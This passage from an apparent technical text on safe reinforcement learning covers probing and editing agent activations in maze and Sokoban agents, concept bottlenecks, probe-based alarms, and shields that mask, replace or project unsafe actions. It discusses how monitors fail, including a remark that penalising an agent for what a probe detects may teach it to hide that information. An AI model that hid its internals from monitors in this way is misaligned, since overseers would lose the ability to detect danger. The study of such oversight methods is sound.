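Two of the agents had no explicit search. Their activations moderately improved action prediction but did not help predict whether the agent would step on a randomly chosen blue tile within five steps. Chung and colleagues suggest that the agents ignored the tile because it had no effect on the reward. A hazard that the reward function leaves out may likewise be missing from the activations.

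Another way to predict behaviour is to run the policy in a learned model of the environment and record what it does. This requires no access to activations, but it depends heavily on the model's accuracy. When Chung and colleagues deliberately made the model inaccurate, MuZero-style plans still predicted actions more reliably, while the results for events were mixed.

### How code copies or overwrites activations

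Neural network libraries let a programmer attach a function to a layer. The library calls the function each time the layer has computed its output. PyTorch, a widely used library, calls the function itself a hook, whereas here the hook is the place where it attaches. The following code defines one function that reads and one that writes:

```python
saved = {}

def read(layer, inputs, output):
    saved["copy"] = output.detach().clone()

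def overwrite(layer, inputs, output):
    edited = output.clone()
    edited[:, 55, row, column] = 5.5
    return edited

handle = layer.register_forward_hook(overwrite)
probabilities = policy(observation)
handle.remove()
```

The function `read` only monitors the forward pass, which continues with the original numbers because `read` returns nothing. The function `overwrite` returns an edited copy, which PyTorch passes to the next layer instead of the original. The policy's parameters stay the same. The last line detaches the function so that later forward passes don't include the edit.

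### Redirecting an agent in a maze

The edit in the code comes from *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), which studied an existing network with 3.5 million parameters that moves through a maze towards a piece of cheese. In training, the cheese was always in the top-right corner region. When it is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Predictions of where it would go, based on three distances in the maze, were 82.4% accurate, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese. An observer without access to the network's internals can therefore partly anticipate when the agent will fail by going to the corner.

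One layer about halfway through the network outputs 128 grids of 16 × 16 numbers, or 32,768 activations. Mini and colleagues plotted the grids for different cheese positions and found 11 whose high values followed the cheese. To test whether the network used these 11 grids, they replaced them with the same grids from a forward pass on another maze. Across 200 mazes, this changed the most probable action at the fork between cheese and corner in 40% of cases when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The grids therefore affect behaviour mainly, but not only, through the cheese's location.

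Setting a single activation to 5.5 often sent the agent past the real cheese to the matching part of the maze. The edit did not work for every location and was less effective far from the route to the top-right corner. Mini and colleagues measured success by the geometric mean of the probabilities of the actions along the path to the target. In small mazes, this was 0.647 after editing one grid and 0.695 after editing all 11. Moving the actual cheese worked better, so other parts of the network must also encode its location.

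Mini and colleagues also computed a vector by subtracting the activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with cheese. Subtracting this vector during a forward pass made the agent much less likely to head for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the top-right corner attracted the agent to the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the agent away. An engineer therefore cannot infer the effect of adding a vector from the effect of subtracting it, or vice versa.

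### Decoding a plan in Sokoban

Two years later, in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a whole plan rather than a single goal location. Their Sokoban agent was a DRC, one of the two types without explicit search in Chung and colleagues' comparison. The agent performs three rounds of computation per step and carries a memory, the cell state, from one round to the next. Each of its three layers stores 32 numbers for every square of the 8 × 8 board.

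Bush and colleagues guessed that a planning agent would represent two concepts for each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. The value of each is up, down, left, right or never. The agent's later moves in a recorded episode determine these values, so no one had to label the squares by hand.

They then trained probes, small models that read a concept from activations. For a square with activations g, the probe computes one score for each value k:

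score(k) = w_k · g

Each of the five possible values k has a vector w_k of 32 learned weights, and the probe outputs the value with the highest score. The probe has only 5 × 32 = 160 parameters, too few to work out a plan by itself. As a control, Bush and colleagues trained probes on the raw observation, and these performed far worse. Adding the activations of the eight neighbouring squares to the probe's input barely improved its performance, which suggests that the network stores information about each square at that square's own position.

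Applying the probes to all 64 squares produces a map of arrows. The arrows usually form connected routes from boxes to targets, though often with a mistake such as a missing arrow. The routes grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets over successive rounds of computation. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps before its first move, the decoded plans became better predictions of its later behaviour. When they added a wall across a planned route, the plan changed to a detour. But when they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the plan changed only in some levels.

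### Making the agent carry out another plan

To test whether the decoded plan controls behaviour, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short and a long solution. The agent normally chose the short one. In one set, the agent had two paths to the boxes, and in the other, a box had two routes to its target. They made 25 designs for each set, then rotated and reflected them to produce 200 levels per set.

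The edit uses the probe's own weights. To make the agent represent the value k at a square, the code adds w_k to the activations there:

g′ = g + w_k

At every step, the code added the vector for "never" to the squares along the short route. It also added a direction vector at the start of the long route until the agent, or the box, had set off that way. The edit succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, Bush and colleagues repeated the procedure with random vectors of similar length.

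| Edited layer | Agent takes the long path | With random vectors | Box takes the long route | With random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

In the path levels, the random vectors used as a baseline succeeded in about 30% of attempts, with a standard deviation of more than 30 percentage points, so some of them diverted the agent quite often. The clearest result is the box edit at the third layer, which succeeded in 80.6% of attempts, compared with 4.1% for random vectors.

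The strength of the edit also mattered. Multiplying the vectors by a small factor had little effect, while a large factor pushed the activations outside their normal range, and success fell again. Leaving out the "never" vectors also reduced success, especially in the path levels.

Edits could also improve the agent's play. In another 200 levels, the obvious first push blocked a corridor that the agent needed later, and the agent solved none of them unaided. Adding a vector for stepping into the corridor, or for pushing the box out of the way, let it solve some of them. At the second layer, the stepping vector was highly successful, but the pushing vector was no better than a random one. An engineer therefore has to test such an edit for the particular layer and concept.

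### Why a successful edit is stronger evidence than an accurate probe

An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information it reads, but the network may not use that information. In the lava grid, a probe might read the colour of the walls perfectly because it is in the image, even if the colour has no influence on the agent's moves. Chung and colleagues' results are hard to interpret for the same reason. Activations may improve predictions because they contain a plan, or only because they describe the current state in a form that is easier to learn from.

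An edit tests whether the information affects behaviour, but the probe's score can't show whether it worked, because adding w_k always raises the score for k by w_k · w_k, whatever the network does with the activations. For example, if g is (0.5, 1), the vector for "never" is (1, 0) and the vector for "right" is (0, 1), the scores are 0.5 and 1, so the reading is "right". Adding the vector for "never" changes g to (1.5, 1) and the reading to "never". In the experiment, the evidence that the edit affected behaviour is that the agent then walked the long way round. The decoded plans also showed the rest of the long route, although the edit had set a direction only at the start of the route.

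Even when an edit succeeds, other parts of the network may do the same job, as they did in the maze. A successful edit also doesn't show how often the probe is wrong, which matters if the probe is used to trigger an alarm. Editing is a less dependable safeguard than replacing the action, because code that replaces a proposed action determines what the environment receives, while even the most successful edit in Sokoban failed in 1.2% of attempts.

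### Policies built from named concepts

An engineer can avoid searching through unlabelled activations by designing the policy around concepts from the start. A concept bottleneck is a layer whose values stand for named facts, such as "the door is open". One part of the network, g, predicts the concepts from the state, and another part, f, chooses the action from the concepts alone:

π(s) = f(g(s))

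Saulières distinguishes policies whose form makes them interpretable from explanations produced after training. One way to produce such an explanation is to train a simpler policy to imitate the original, but then the person inspects a different policy from the one that acts. With a concept bottleneck, the person inspects the policy that acts. If the value of the concept "door open" is wrong, the person can correct it, and f recomputes the action.

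Training g requires labelled examples. *LICORICE* (Ye, Milani and colleagues, 2024) reduced the number needed by alternating between concept training and ordinary reinforcement learning, and requesting labels only for states on which several versions of the concept predictor disagreed. In five small environments, including the Atari games Pong and Boxing, the agents reached nearly 100% of the maximum reward with 300 to 5,000 labelled states, compared with 1 to 15 million for an earlier method.

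However, the "maximum" here is the reward of an agent that received perfect concept labels. The comparison therefore measures how much reward the agent loses by predicting concepts from few labels, not how much it loses by having to base every decision on concepts. When GPT-4o, a model from 2024, supplied the labels, the agents reached 83% and 88% of the maximum in two grid environments and less than 25% in the other three. Newer models may label more accurately.

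Ye and colleagues tested corrections by adding errors to the concept predictions, for example by changing each discrete concept at random with probability 0.2. Reward fell sharply, then recovered as they restored more concepts to their true values. They restored the most useful concepts first, but a person making corrections at run time may not know which concepts those are.

Deleting a concept can stop an agent from relying on a shortcut. In Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball, so an agent can learn to track the paddle instead. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found that an ordinary deep agent failed to catch the ball when they hid the opponent. Saliency maps, which highlight influential parts of an image, had made its moves look sensible. The researchers' own agents compute relations between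 objects, such as distance and speed, and choose actions with a decision tree. The researchers removed the opponent's position from the distance relation, so training had to produce a policy that follows the ball.

On nine Atari games, these agents scored about as well as ordinary deep agents or better. However, Delfosse and colleagues gave them the objects' positions and properties from the games' internal data, so the test left out the errors that a real object detector would make.

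*Prism* (2026) also reports that a bottleneck caused no measurable loss of performance in an agent that plays the board game Go. The agent won every game against the program GnuGo. Replacing its moves with random legal ones whenever one particular concept was active, which was in 15.4% of states, cut its win rate to 51.8%. Some of that drop may be due to the harm random moves do in any position, rather than to the concept's importance.

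A bottleneck lowers reward when it has too few concepts or predicts them too inaccurately. Raman, Milani and Fang (2026), in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, measured both effects, with reward scaled from 0 to 100. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, agents with two concepts scored at most 38. Agents with three concepts reached 77 when the predictions were 95% accurate, but only 43 when they were 85% accurate. At 95% accuracy, agents scored 93 in a grid environment but fell short of near-optimal reward in Pong and in a simulation of insulin dosing.

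The reason for the loss is that the policy has to treat two states alike if their concepts are the same. If an engineer includes "wall on the left" but forgets "lava on the right", the policy cannot distinguish the tile beside the lava from a safe one. Raman and colleagues measure this by ε, the largest difference in action values between any two states with identical concepts. They prove that the loss in return is at most

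2ε / (1 − γ)²

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, this bound is 2 out of a possible 10 for ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9. Like the bound for PAINT, it guarantees nothing at γ = 0.99.

Their algorithm selects the concepts that best separate states with different action values. Selecting concepts this way also made corrections more useful. When the researchers corrected a random half of the concepts at run time, agents with these concepts scored 87% higher in the grid environment than agents with concepts from the best competing method, but only 4% higher in Pong and 0.5% in Boxing. The algorithm can select only from concepts that people or a language model have already listed.

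### Turning a reading into an alarm

To use a probe as a trigger, the program converts its score into an estimated probability of danger and raises an alarm if that probability exceeds a threshold set by an engineer, say 0.9. As with ACTI, choosing the threshold involves a trade-off between misses and false alarms. When danger is rare, even a small false-alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than true ones.

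Suppose that the agent is about to enter lava on 1 step in 1,000, and that a probe catches 95% of these steps and raises a false alarm on 5% of safe ones. In 100,000 steps, 100 are dangerous and 99,900 are safe. The probe catches 95 dangerous steps and misses 5, but it also raises 0.05 × 99,900 = 4,995 false alarms. Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms are true, or 1.9%. In general, if p is the share of dangerous steps, d the share of them that the probe catches and f the false-alarm rate on safe steps:

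share of true alarms = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

The table shows how the result could change with the threshold. The detection and false-alarm rates are invented.

| Threshold | Danger caught | False-alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 5% | 95 | 4,995 | 1.9% |
| Medium | 80% | 0.5% | 80 | about 500 | 14% |
| High | 60% | 0.05% | 60 | about 50 | 55% |

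At the high threshold, most alarms are correct, but the probe misses 40 of the 100 dangerous steps. Overall accuracy doesn't help choose between the thresholds, because a program that never raises an alarm would be right on 99.9% of steps. Bush and colleagues had a similar imbalance in Sokoban, where the correct label for most squares is "never". They therefore used the macro F1 score, which penalizes both false alarms and misses and weights every label equally.

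The best threshold depends on what happens after an alarm. Suppose that an automatic stop reduces reward by 1 unit and always prevents the accident, and that entering lava reduces it by 200, as in Abel and colleagues' grid. At the low threshold, the false alarms reduce reward by 4,995 units, but the 95 true ones prevent a loss of 19,000, so the stops are worthwhile even though 98% of them are unnecessary. If a person checked the alarms instead, at ten seconds each, all 5,090 would take about 14 hours.

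Estimating these rates requires enough examples of dangerous steps. With 20 dangerous steps in the test data, each miss lowers the measured detection rate by five percentage points. If 1 step in 1,000 is dangerous, collecting 100 examples takes about 100,000 steps. The engineer can collect them faster by creating dangerous situations on purpose, but those may differ from the ones that occur naturally.

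The alarm also has to arrive in time. A controller that acts 50 times a second, like the one for the humanoid robot in Munn and colleagues' tests, has 20 milliseconds per step to run the policy, run the monitor and respond. A linear probe needs very little of this time, since reading one concept on all 64 Sokoban squares takes only 64 × 160 = 10,240 multiplications. Simulating the policy five steps ahead takes much longer because it requires repeated passes through both the policy and the model of the environment.

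Unlike ACTI, a probe can trigger a fallback action in the same step, before the agent acts. Averaging the probe's readings over several steps, as ACTI does, would lose some of this advantage. Averaging would also do little against an error that persists while the agent stays in the same kind of state.

### Limits of internal access

Both probes and bottlenecks depend on concepts that someone chose in advance. Bush and colleagues could guess suitable concepts because Sokoban has a simple grid and fixed rules. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025), a dissertation, notes that most work on bottlenecks assumes concepts that are easy to perceive. Recklessness in a manoeuvre, for example, may be harder to perceive than position or colour. The dissertation also calls for more studies of whether bottlenecks are useful to people in practice.

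Probes can also fail on new inputs. Like the policy, a probe returns an answer even when an unfamiliar observation produces activations unlike those in its training data. High average accuracy gives limited protection, because the errors may fall on the states that matter most. In an extreme case, Raman and colleagues prove that an adversary who can flip even a small share of each concept's predictions can make the two most different states look identical to the policy. Further training can also make a probe out of date by changing the activations. Penalising an agent for what a probe detects may encourage it to hide the information.

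Most of the evidence comes from small agents in games and grids. The maze network had 3.5 million parameters, and the main Sokoban results come from one trained agent on an 8 × 8 board. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a second type of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether an ordinary agent in an ordinary environment learns to plan. If an agent doesn't plan, a monitor may be able to read only its choice for the current step.

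## After the choice: correcting an action before it is executed

A post-shield checks an action after the policy has proposed it. Pranger and Könighofer define it as a function of the state and the proposed action:

σ(s, a) = a if risk(s, a) ≤ δ, and f(s, a) otherwise

The risk and the limit δ are the same as for a pre-shield. The new element is the fallback function f, which returns the replacement action. Beside the lava, with δ = 0.05, down and left pass unchanged, and only right triggers the fallback.

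Alshiekh and colleagues build both kinds of shield from the same game between the controller and the environment. The two constructions differ only in the last step, where the pre-shield outputs a list of permitted actions and the post-shield outputs one action.

### Choosing the replacement

The simplest fallback is a fixed action, such as braking or doing nothing. The shield doesn't have to compare alternatives, but the action must be safe in every state where the shield may use it. A backup controller is more flexible because it computes a safe action for the current state. Other fallback functions choose the least risky action, the safe action with the highest estimated value, or a safe action at random. If actions are numbers, such as a speed or a steering angle, the shield can execute the safe action nearest to the proposed one. The shield can also reject the proposal and request another.

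The choice of rule has a large effect beside the lava, where the policy proposes right with probability 0.5 and each rule redistributes that 0.5 differently. The table uses the earlier value estimates of 0.6 for down and 0.5 for left, and its last column again assumes that the agent follows the safest course afterwards.

| What happens to the proposal "right" | Down | Left | Chance of ending in lava |
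|---|---|---|---|
| Least risky action replaces it | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.019 |
| Random safe action replaces it | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.027 |
| Policy samples again until an action passes | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.028 |
| Safe action with the highest value replaces it | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.034 |
| Action mask removes it before the choice | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.028 |

With the least risky action as fallback, the agent executes right with probability 0, down with probability 0.3 and left with probability 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7. Under the mask, the probabilities are 0, 0.6 and 0.4. The policy, risks and limit are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the position of the check. A mask removes right from the distribution and rescales the other probabilities, which preserves the policy's preference for down over left. A post-shield receives only the proposed action, right, and has no information about that preference.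 It replaces every proposal of right with left, so the agent moves left more than twice as often as down.

Sampling again until the policy proposes a safe action gives the same result as the mask, because the safe actions keep their relative probabilities. In this state, it takes two proposals on average. However, a deterministic policy would propose the unsafe action "right" every time, so the loop would never end unless something changed the policy.

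Alshiekh and colleagues pass on the agent's preferences in another way, by having the agent submit a ranking of actions. The shield executes the first safe action and chooses one itself only if every ranked action is unsafe. They tested this in a 15 × 9 grid where a robot had to visit two regions in order without hitting the walls or a moving opponent. Of the versions they compared, only the one with three ranked actions and no penalty for unsafe proposals found the optimal path, while agents that submitted a single action or received penalties settled on worse routes.

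### Projecting onto the nearest safe action

Replacing an action can discard most of what the policy intended. If a policy proposes a speed of 8 metres per second and the limit is 5, a random safe speed might be 1. Projection keeps the executed action as close to the proposal as the safety rule allows. Krasowski and colleagues state this as an optimisation problem:

minimise dist(a, â) over all actions â that are verified as safe in state s

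Here a is the proposed action, and the solution â is the executed one. The engineer must choose the distance measure, which is easy for speeds or forces but may be impossible for a list of separate actions. In the lava grid, for example, it isn't clear whether "down" or "left" is closer to "right".

The optimisation also needs the safety rule in mathematical form. One common choice is a control barrier function h, which gives each state a number that is zero or positive in the safe region and negative outside it. The action has to satisfy

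∇h(s) · (m(s) + b(s)â) ≥ −α(h(s))

The function m describes how the state changes by itself, and b describes the effect of the action. The left side is therefore the rate at which h changes. The function α is zero at zero and increases with h, so h can fall quickly while the system is well inside the safe region, but must fall more slowly near the boundary and cannot fall at all once it gets there.

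Suppose a vehicle is approaching a wall and the policy sets its speed v directly. Let h be the distance to the wall in metres, so h changes at the rate −v, and let α(h) = 0.5h. The condition is then −v ≥ −0.5h, or v ≤ 0.5h. At 10 metres from the wall, the limit is 5 metres per second, and projection reduces a proposed speed of 8 to 5. At 2 metres, the limit is 1 metre per second. A proposal below the limit passes unchanged.

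If the action enters the equations of motion linearly, as in this example, and the distance measure is Euclidean, the problem is a quadratic program, which standard software solves efficiently. Finding h is the hard part. A real car cannot change its speed instantly, so h would have to include the braking distance, and moving obstacles make h even harder to find.

A second approach, model predictive control, searches for a whole sequence of actions. The first action must be as close as possible to the proposed one, every predicted state must be safe, and the sequence must end in a safe region where a known controller can keep the system indefinitely. The shield executes only the first action, then solves the problem again at the next step. If it finds no solution, it continues with the previous sequence until the system reaches the safe region or it finds a new solution.

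Projection replaces an unsafe action with the nearest safe one, which usually lies on the edge of the safe set. Krasowski and colleagues found in their experiments that such an action often left few safe actions at the next step, so several unsafe proposals in a row quickly left the agent with very few options. Small numerical errors could also push an action outside the safe set. They suggest projecting to a point some distance inside the set instead. Their survey also cites Fisac and colleagues, who favour the action that moves the system furthest from danger because, they argue, it performs better than projection in uncertain real environments.

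### Rejecting a proposal and requesting another

The action pruning of Abel and colleagues does not choose a replacement. Their protocol program tests the proposed action and, if the overseer forbids it, sends nothing to the environment. It returns the same state to the agent with a strongly negative reward, and the agent proposes another action. The loop continues until a proposal passes:

```python
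def choose(state, reward):
    action = agent(state, reward)
    while forbidden(state, action):
        reward = penalty(state, action)
        action = agent(state, reward)
    return action
```

From the agent's side, the forbidden action appears to have had no effect except for the penalty.

The penalty normally ends the loop. Suppose a Q-learning agent beside the lava estimates 0.9 for right and 0.6 for down, with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9. It proposes right, and the program returns a reward of −200 and the same state. The new estimate for right is 0.9 + 0.1 × (−200 + 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.9), or about −19.1. Down now has the highest estimate, so the agent proposes it next unless it explores at random. The penalty would not change a fixed policy, so the program would then need a limit on the number of attempts and a fallback action.

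Abel and colleagues tested the method in Catcher, a simplified version of the video game Pong, to which they added a large negative reward for exceeding a speed limit. For one group of agents, a program blocked every action that would have broken the limit. Both groups used TRPO, a policy-based algorithm. After 400,000 actions, the unprotected agents had nearly caught up in mean performance, but their total return was around five times worse. An early gap was to be expected, because the protected agents could never receive the speeding penalty. The more informative result is that the artificial repeated states did not visibly harm learning.

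A second test used pruning to speed up learning. A simulated taxi had to collect a passenger and deliver them to a destination on a 10 × 10 grid. The program blocked attempts to drop the passenger anywhere else and returned a small penalty of 0.01, so the agent did not have to explore a large part of the state space. A Q-learning agent earned substantially more reward with pruning, and R-MAX, an algorithm that learns a model of the environment, effectively solved the task after a few episodes.

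### What the pruning rule guarantees

An overseer rarely knows the exact value of each action. Abel and colleagues therefore assume that the overseer has estimates Q_H that differ from the true optimal values Q* by at most β in every state and for every action. The program permits an action only if its estimate is close to the highest one:

Q_H(s, a) ≥ max Q_H(s, a′) − 2β

This rule never removes an optimal action a*. The overseer underestimates a* by at most β, so Q_H(s, a*) ≥ Q*(s, a*) − β. No action has a higher true value than a*, and the overseer overestimates any action by at most β, so the highest estimate is at most Q*(s, a*) + β. The estimate for a* is therefore within 2β of the highest estimate, so the rule keeps a*.

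The rule also limits how bad a permitted action can be. Its true value is at least its estimate minus β. Its estimate is at least the highest estimate minus 2β, and the highest estimate is at least Q*(s, a*) − β. Together these give

Q*(s, a) ≥ Q*(s, a*) − 4β

Suppose β = 0.05 and the overseer estimates 0.70 for down, 0.62 for left and 0.45 for right. The cut-off is 0.60, so the program removes only right. The true value of right is at most 0.50 and the true value of down is at least 0.65, so right cannot be optimal.

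Abel and colleagues then state the same limit for the agent's whole policy, namely that its value is never more than 4β below the optimum. Their proof does not support this. The quantity Q*(s, a) assumes that the agent acts optimally after the current step, but an agent under this rule may choose another slightly inferior action at the next step, and the one after that. Let D be the largest gap between the optimal value and the value of any policy that uses only permitted actions. The first step costs at most 4β, and the remaining steps cost at most D, discounted by γ. Hence D ≤ 4β + γD, which gives

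D ≤ 4β / (1 − γ)

A minimal example shows that the loss can be this large. An environment has a single state and two actions that both return to that state. One action gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 1 − 4β, so their true values differ by exactly 4β. If the overseer underestimates the better action by β and overestimates the worse one by β, the estimates differ by only 2β, and both actions pass. An agent that always takes the worse action loses 4β at every step, or 4β / (1 − γ) in total. With β = 0.05 and γ = 0.9, this is 2 out of a possible 10, whereas the published bound allows a loss of only 0.2. With γ = 0.99, the loss is 20 out of 100.

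The limit on single actions is still useful against catastrophes because it requires only rough estimates. In the grid with a reward of −200 for lava, an overseer whose estimates err by up to 10 removes every action more than 40 below the best. A move that leads straight into lava is about 200 below, so the program always blocks it. A move with a 10% chance of lava is only about 20 below and may pass. The guarantee also requires the error to stay within β everywhere, so one badly misjudged state can remove the optimal action or admit a disastrous one.

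### Comparing replacement, projection and masking

Krasowski and colleagues compared the three approaches on two control tasks, balancing an inverted pendulum and holding a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) at a fixed point while random forces disturbed it. The simulated drone moved only in a vertical plane, which left six state variables and two actions. For each task, they computed a region from which a safe action always exists, and all three approaches used the same region.

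They trained agents with five algorithms, using ten random seeds for each. TD3 and SAC output continuous actions, DQN chooses from a list, and PPO was used in a continuous and a discrete version. They tested two replacement rules, one that substitutes a random safe action and one that uses a backup controller. For continuous actions, they had to devise their own form of masking, which compresses the full range of actions into the safe range. If the full range is −10 to 10 and the safe range is −4 to 4, a proposed 5 becomes 2. This changes every action, including those already safe, and requires both ranges to have the same centre.

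No agent with a safeguard left the safe region. Without a safeguard, the trained quadrotor agents had violation rates of 0.94 to 0.96 with continuous PPO, TD3 and SAC, but discrete PPO had no violations in the final test. The table gives the mean reward over 30 test episodes with the quadrotor, where values closer to zero are better. Every agent learned from the action it had proposed.

| Safeguard | TD3 | PPO, continuous | PPO, discrete |
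|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.90 | −0.86 | −0.11 |
| Replacement with a random safe action | −0.19 | −0.39 | −0.13 |
| Replacement by a backup controller | −0.26 | −0.27 | −0.34 |
| Projection | −0.25 | −0.31 | −0.34 |
| Masking | −0.16 | −0.43 | −0.25 |

Krasowski and colleagues conclude that replacement performed best on average over the five algorithms, but the rankings varied by algorithm. Masking had the highest reward with TD3 and the lowest of the four safeguards with continuous PPO, and the better replacement rule also varied. Many of the gaps are small compared with the variation between episodes. With TD3, for example, masking and random replacement differed by 0.03, with standard deviations of 0.03 and 0.04.

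Intervention rates differed more clearly. With SAC, the shield altered 5% of actions under random replacement and 52% under projection. With TD3, the rates were 12% and 26%, and with continuous PPO, 23% and 47%. A likely reason is the edge effect described above, since an agent that stays near the boundary has more chances to propose an unsafe action. The published masking rates are not comparable because they measure the size of the safe set relative to its size at the target position instead of counting altered steps.

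A few earlier comparisons gave mixed results. According to the survey in the same work, Ceusters and colleagues obtained better results from a backup controller than from random safe actions in an energy management task. Brosowsky and colleagues found that masking converged slightly faster than projection in a driving task. Wang found that a masked agent reached its goal less often than one with projection, but the masked agent had only three actions to choose from. Pranger and Könighofer's 2026 library offers a wrapper for each kind of shield, but their experiments test only the pre-shield.

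The benchmark therefore supports replacement as a reasonable first choice for small control problems, especially since it was the easiest to implement for continuous actions. The evidence against projection is weaker than it looks from the averages, because its results improved considerably when the agent received a penalty for unsafe proposals. Both tasks also involve holding a system steady, without the moving obstacles, long routes or camera images that would make the safe set much harder to find.

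### Compatibility and learning

The main advantage of a post-shield is that it works with any learning algorithm, including those that cannot take an action mask. An engineer can also add one to a policy that has finished training. Alshiekh and colleagues tested a shield on an agent that played the Atari game Seaquest from screen images. The shield made the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out and kept it from surfacing too early without any rescued divers. The agent never broke either rule, and its score stayed about the same.

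The disadvantage is that the agent may learn the wrong lesson from a correction. If it proposes moving right beside the lava, the shield substitutes the least risky action, moving left, so both proposals have the same effect. If the learner records the proposed action, it may rate moving right as a good move. This does no harm while the shield is active, but the agent has no reason to stop proposing right. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore require the shield to stay active after training. Penalizing unsafe proposals doesn't remove this requirement, because the final policy may still make them.

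The fallback function also affects whether learning converges. The convergence argument of Alshiekh and colleagues requires that the rule for replacing an unsafe proposal not change over time, though it may depend on the state. Choosing the least risky action meets this condition if the risks are fixed, and so does choosing at random with fixed probabilities. Choosing the safe action with the highest estimated value does not, because the estimates change during training. Having the agent submit a ranking of actions avoids the problem, because the ranking counts as the agent's action and the shield always treats the same ranking in the same way.

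Masking avoids a mismatch between the proposed and executed actions, but it has to rate every action, while a post-shield with a fixed fallback rates only the proposed one. The post-shield loses part of this advantage if its fallback is the least risky action or a random safe one, because it then has to examine the alternatives after each unsafe proposal.

Most post-shields only prevent harm. *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) presents a shield that also makes a trained policy eventually reach certain goals, such as a charging station that a factory robot has to keep visiting. The shield gradually shifts the policy's action probabilities towards the goal. An operator can adjust the strength of the shift during operation, keeping it low while the robot does its normal task and raising it when the battery runs down so that the robot goes to the charger promptly. The method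 needs a map of the possible transitions but not their probabilities. It also needs the policy's full distribution over actions, whereas an ordinary post-shield checks only the proposed action.

Unlike most of the shielding literature, Anand and colleagues call a shield a pre-shield if it is active while the policy is being trained and a post-shield if an engineer adds it at deployment. Under the definition used here, a shield that replaces proposed actions is a post-shield in both training and deployment.

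### Corrections that come too late

A post-shield acts at the last point before execution, when a safe outcome may no longer be possible. In an example from Abel and colleagues, an overseer can brake a slow car just before it reaches an obstacle, but has to recognise the danger much earlier if the car is moving fast. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop. If the command takes half a second to reach the brakes, the car travels a further 10 metres before it starts to slow. A check that tests only whether the next position is free of obstacles would approve every action until it was too late to stop.

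The shield therefore has to check whether a safe continuation exists after the action, as the water tank's shield does. The model also has to include the delay. If a command takes effect one step late, the shield has to check it against the state the agent will be in by then, which depends on the commands already sent but not yet in effect.

The check also takes time. Projection solves an optimisation problem at every step, and the agent must choose again whenever the pruning loop rejects a proposal. Abel and colleagues' program returns the same state after a rejection, which is accurate in a grid world where nothing changes until the agent acts. A moving robot, however, would have changed position by the time the agent made a second proposal. A real-time system therefore needs a deadline after which it executes a prepared fallback.

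### States without a safe fallback

A fallback helps only if it is safer than the proposal. Suppose an engineer lowers the limit beside the lava to δ = 0.005 and uses down as a fixed fallback. The policy proposes left, whose risk of 0.01 now exceeds the limit, so the shield replaces it with down, whose risk is 0.04. The correction makes the agent four times as likely to end in lava. If the fallback had been the least risky action, the shield would have returned left. The shield should therefore compare the two risks before it replaces a proposal with a fixed fallback.

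Krasowski and colleagues prove by induction that a verified safe action exists at every step under two conditions. The system must start in a state with at least one such action, and the check may approve an action only if every state it could lead to also has one. The guarantee does not hold if an engineer switches the shield on when the system is already in danger, or if the real system behaves in a way that the model excludes.

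Projection can fail even when a safe action exists, because rounding errors may prevent the software from finding a solution. When this happened, Krasowski and colleagues had to reuse earlier solutions or switch to a backup controller, which is one reason they did not recommend projection in general.

In traffic, the agent may have no action that prevents every collision, since another driver can hit a stationary car. Engineers therefore often require only that the agent not cause a collision. This weaker requirement makes a guarantee possible, but the guarantee does not cover collisions that other road users make inevitable.

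## After execution: rewards, logs and the learning update

After an action reaches the environment, an overseer can still record it, end the episode, change the reward, edit the learning record, or alter the training run. Ending the episode helps when danger builds up over several steps. If the agent has slid onto the tile beside the lava, ending the episode there prevents its next move. In a simulator, a reset also restores the environment, but with a physical robot, a person may have to do that by hand.

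### Four ways to record a corrected action

Suppose the agent is beside the lava, the policy proposes moving right, and a post-shield executes a move left instead. The agent receives a reward of 0 and arrives at the tile to the left. The reward and next state come from the executed action, but the designer still has to choose which action the training code stores with them. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four options.

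The table lists them with an illustrative penalty of 1 for an unsafe proposal. It also shows how Q-learning would update its estimates, which start at 0.9 for right and 0.5 for left. The updates use α = 0.1, γ = 0.9 and a highest estimate of 0.6 on the next tile.

| What the learner stores | Learning record (state, action, reward, next state) | New estimate for right | New estimate for left |
|---|---|---|---|
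| Proposed action | (beside lava, right, 0, left tile) | 0.864 | 0.5 |
| Proposed action with penalty | (beside lava, right, −1, left tile) | 0.764 | 0.5 |
| Executed action | (beside lava, left, 0, left tile) | 0.9 | 0.504 |
| Both | (beside lava, right, −1, left tile) and (beside lava, left, 0, left tile) | 0.764 | 0.504 |

Storing the executed action accurately records what happened, but the agent never gets to try moving right, so its estimate for right stays at 0.9 and it keeps proposing that move. If the learner stores the proposed action instead, the estimate for right gradually approaches 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, the value of moving left, and the agent comes to prefer down, at 0.6. If left were the best move, right and left would end up with equal estimates, and the penalty would break the tie.

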